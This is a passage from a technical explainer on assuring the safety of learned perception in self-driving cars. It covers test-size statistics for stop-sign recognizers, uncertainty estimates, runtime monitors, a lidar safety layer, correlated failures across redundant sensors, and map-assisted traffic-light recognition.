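| GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The warnings and the GPS check together raise the permitted bound from 0.15% to 0.25%, but a label error rate of 1 in 1,000 brings it back to 0.15%.

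The stop-sign maker would have far fewer misses to work with. Suppose the recognizer misses 20 signs in 10,000 random approaches, 12 of them with a warning. The trial's rate of unflagged misses, 0.08%, is below the claimed limit, but the upper bound on the true rate is above it. Multiplying separate bounds for m and d gives an upper bound of about 0.20%, and counting the 8 unflagged misses directly gives a tighter one of 0.14%. At these rates, the maker would need about 68,000 approaches for an even chance of supporting the claim. If the warnings caught 90% of misses instead of 60%, a trial of 6,294 approaches that allows two unflagged misses would succeed 87% of the time.

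The maker also has to limit false warnings, since a system that flags everything has no unflagged misses but is useless. Bloomfield and colleagues describe tests on pictures of German traffic signs in which some methods gave a confident wrong answer for less than 0.1% of pictures and a confident right answer for more than 80%. These methods may therefore have flagged nearly a fifth of the pictures. A vehicle that braked needlessly that often would be unpleasant to ride in and risky to drive behind.

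Those tests also didn't cover missed signs, because every picture contained a sign and the program only had to name it. When an object detector misses a stop sign, it may output no box, and then there is no low score to serve as a warning. The maker needs a measure of doubt for the whole scene, such as "there may be a sign here", and has to test that measure on missed signs.

### Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

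Warnings are most useful on images unlike the training data, but only some methods of estimating uncertainty can detect such images. In one method that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, the network outputs a prediction P and a confidence value c. During training, the program computes the loss for cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the correct answer. A low c moves the result toward T, which reduces the loss on hard images, while a penalty discourages a low c on easy ones. The method can detect unfamiliar conditions, but c is not a probability, and engineers have to find a new threshold whenever they retrain the model.

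Another method makes random changes to the most important parts of an image and counts how often the network's answer stays the same. This reveals unstable answers but is a poor test for unfamiliar images, because a network can give the same wrong answer to all the altered copies. Mahin and colleagues' night tests showed that accurate scores on reported objects are not enough either.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a simulation to show how often one learned estimate of uncertainty failed on new scenarios and what happened when it did. The simulated car follows another car and keeps to its lane by camera. The researchers trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one, to estimate the car's possible true positions from the output of its vision programs. The controller acts on the most dangerous position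 in the range. For example, if the vision programs put the car ahead at 30 meters and the range is 22 to 35, the controller brakes as if the distance were 22.

The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect vision, the car was safe in all of them. With the real vision programs, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average. It made all 15 bad-weather scenarios safe with one controller, but only 6 of 15 with another.

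Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the range always contains the true position and their measure of danger ranks positions correctly. On scenarios outside the training data, the range contained the true position 91.2% of the time. In all 12 scenarios where the correction failed, the true position had at some point been outside the range. An error rate of almost 9% is far too high to support the stop-sign claim. Like the margins from conformal prediction, the correction also can't help when the recognizer misses a sign completely, because there is no distance to correct.

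### Monitors

A monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks the recognizer and can override it. The monitor template by Bloomfield and colleagues has three kinds of "guard" and a recovery function. An environment guard checks the conditions, for instance with a light meter. A health guard checks the model's state, such as whether its answers are stable. A behavior guard checks for impossible outputs, such as a sign that jumps 30 meters between frames. The recovery function might slow or stop the vehicle.

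The guards in the example use no machine learning, so that engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Specialists at the workshops still found many defeaters. A guard may react too slowly, and one that is too sensitive can cause dangerous braking. A guard that relies on the same data as the recognizer may fail at the same time.

A more basic problem with stop signs is that a behavior guard cannot distinguish a missed sign from normal operation, because "no sign" is the correct output on most stretches of road. To catch the miss, the guard would have to detect the sign on its own, which is the task that required machine learning.

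Obstacles are easier to check because a simple program can detect that something is in the way without knowing what it is. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design with a lidar detector that uses geometry instead of learning. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. From this, engineers can calculate the highest speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the safety layer brakes.

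The earlier design also braked for obstacles in the next lane. The new one lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection to decide which obstacles matter. Safety standards normally forbid using unverified outputs this way. Bansal and colleagues prove that the new design keeps the guarantee against missed obstacles if the detected lanes are correct and neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output.

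They tested the design in a simulator by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, so the car behaved as if it had overlooked a parked obstacle. Each result in the table comes from ten runs.

| System | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier safety layer | 0% | 10% |
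| Safety layer with lane data | 0% | 70% |

In a separate test, the safety layer also sent the obstacle's position to the route planner, and the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs instead of just stopping.

Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence, since they support an upper bound of about 26% on the chance of a collision per run. The case for safety therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions that obstacles do not move toward the vehicle, the sensors work and the lane data is correct. In the main test, a single network produced both the lanes and the obstacle detections, so one fault could make it miss an obstacle and misplace the lane. The safety layer might then ignore an obstacle straight ahead. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee and argue that a vehicle with the wrong lane data is in danger anyway.

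The lidar layer cannot read a stop sign, but it could stop the vehicle for a crossing guard standing still in the road, even if the recognizer misses the sign in her hand.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Adding sensors seems to give large improvements cheaply. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.9. The majority finds an object if at least three do, which has a probability of

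10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991.

The vote cuts the miss rate from 10% to 0.9%, which is still almost nine times the stop-sign bound. If the vehicle stopped whenever any one sensor reported a sign, it would miss a sign only when all five sensors did, once in 100,000 approaches. But it would also stop for every sensor's false alarms.

Both results hold only if failures are independent. Two cameras that each miss 15% of objects would both miss about 2% if their failures were independent (0.15² = 0.0225). If a tenth of each camera's misses instead had a shared cause, such as a branch in front of the sign, both cameras would miss 1.5% of objects for that reason and another 1.8% by coincidence (0.135² ≈ 0.018), for a total of 3.3%.

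Shared causes matter more as the cameras improve. If each camera misses 1% of objects, both would miss the same object 1 time in 10,000 with independent misses, but about 11 times in 10,000 with a tenth of the misses shared. In the second case, almost all the joint misses come from the shared cause, so fixing either camera's other weaknesses would hardly reduce them.

### How often vision models fail together

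To measure how strongly errors coincide, researchers use the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if two equally accurate models always fail together. If each model fails with probability p, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured this correlation for networks that classify small images, such as handwritten characters and the CIFAR-10 pictures. The networks varied in training data, design and starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation was close to 0.60. The table shows what that would mean for a pair of cameras.

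| Miss rate of each camera | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with a tenth of misses shared | Both miss, with a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 4% | 0.16% | 0.53% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.60% |

With a correlation of 0.6, a second camera removes less than half of the misses in every row.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make different errors. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far from independent. These were early experiments on simple images, so 0.60 is not an estimate for road cameras, but they are a good reason not to assume independence without evidence.

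If two recognizers missed signs independently, each could miss 3.2% of them and the pair would still meet the bound of 1 in 1,000. The maker could support that with about 115 approaches per recognizer without a miss, instead of 2,995. But at that miss rate, a correlation of 0.03 between their misses nearly doubles the joint failure rate. If the maker checks for joint misses directly, it needs 2,995 approaches without one, so it saves no testing.

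Gleirscher and colleagues, whose train design depends on independent pairs of programs, propose a different check. For each image, they would find the pixels that determined each program's answer and run a statistical test for dependence between the two sets of pixels. If they found dependence, they would retrain the network or change its design. This check could reveal that two programs work in the same way, but it would not show that their misses are independent, because they can rely on different parts of an image and still both fail when the obstacle is dark.

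Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using different kinds of input data, or accepting some dependence and justifying a limit on it. They also distinguish shared causes by whether the resulting errors differ. Rain may degrade every sensor, but probably in different ways, so the vehicle can detect the disagreement. An object missing from all the training data is more dangerous because the sensors may all miss it, leaving no disagreement to detect.

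### Traffic lights and maps

A map provides very different information from a camera, and a Brazilian study shows how much it can help. In *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019), Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 detector on German and American images to find traffic lights and tell green ones from red or yellow ones. (The summary by Bloomfield and colleagues lists Brazilian training images too.) The detector's average precision was 0.85 on German test images, 0.55 on Brazilian and 0.51 on American. The American result was the worst even though the training data included images from the same collection, so unfamiliar places cannot fully explain the low scores.

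Possatti and colleagues then added a map of the traffic lights along five routes in the city of Vitória. When their test car comes within 100 meters of a mapped light, the software calculates where the light should appear in the camera image. It uses the detection closest to that position and ignores any that are too far away. If no detection is close enough, the car treats the light as out of order and slows down, stopping if necessary.

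According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the system with the map correctly identified 96% of red lights within 100 meters, and 94% of its "green" reports were right. Most errors were missed lights, usually far away, and it rarely confused red with green. The 96% is not directly comparable with an average precision of 0.55, partly because the system with the map only had to handle the lights on its route. The evidence comes from one city, with few details about the conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that it might support a claim of 95% correct identification in Vitória, but with only 60% confidence.

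The map is valuable mainly because it provides a warning when the recognizer misses a traffic light. With a camera alone, the car cannot distinguish a missed light from a road without one, but with the map it can stop if a mapped light isn't detected.

The stop-sign maker cannot take credit for its map again, because its bound of 1 in 1,000 already assumes that the map lacks 4% of signs. It could improve the map, however. If the map lacked only 1% of signs, the recognizer could miss 1 in 250, and the present one, at 1 in 500, would have some margin. Supporting the 1% figure with 95% confidence would take little testing, since 299 random approaches to stop signs are enough if every sign is on the map.

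This calculation again assumes that the recognizer does as well on unmapped signs as on others, but the way engineers make the map can make that false. Possatti and colleagues located the lights by running their detector on a recorded drive and having people remove the false and irrelevant detections. A light that the detector missed throughout that drive would be absent from the map unless someone added it by hand, and the detector would probably miss it again later. If the stop-sign maker built its map in the same way, the unmapped signs would be mostly those its recognizer misses. The maker should have people survey the signs without using the recognizer.
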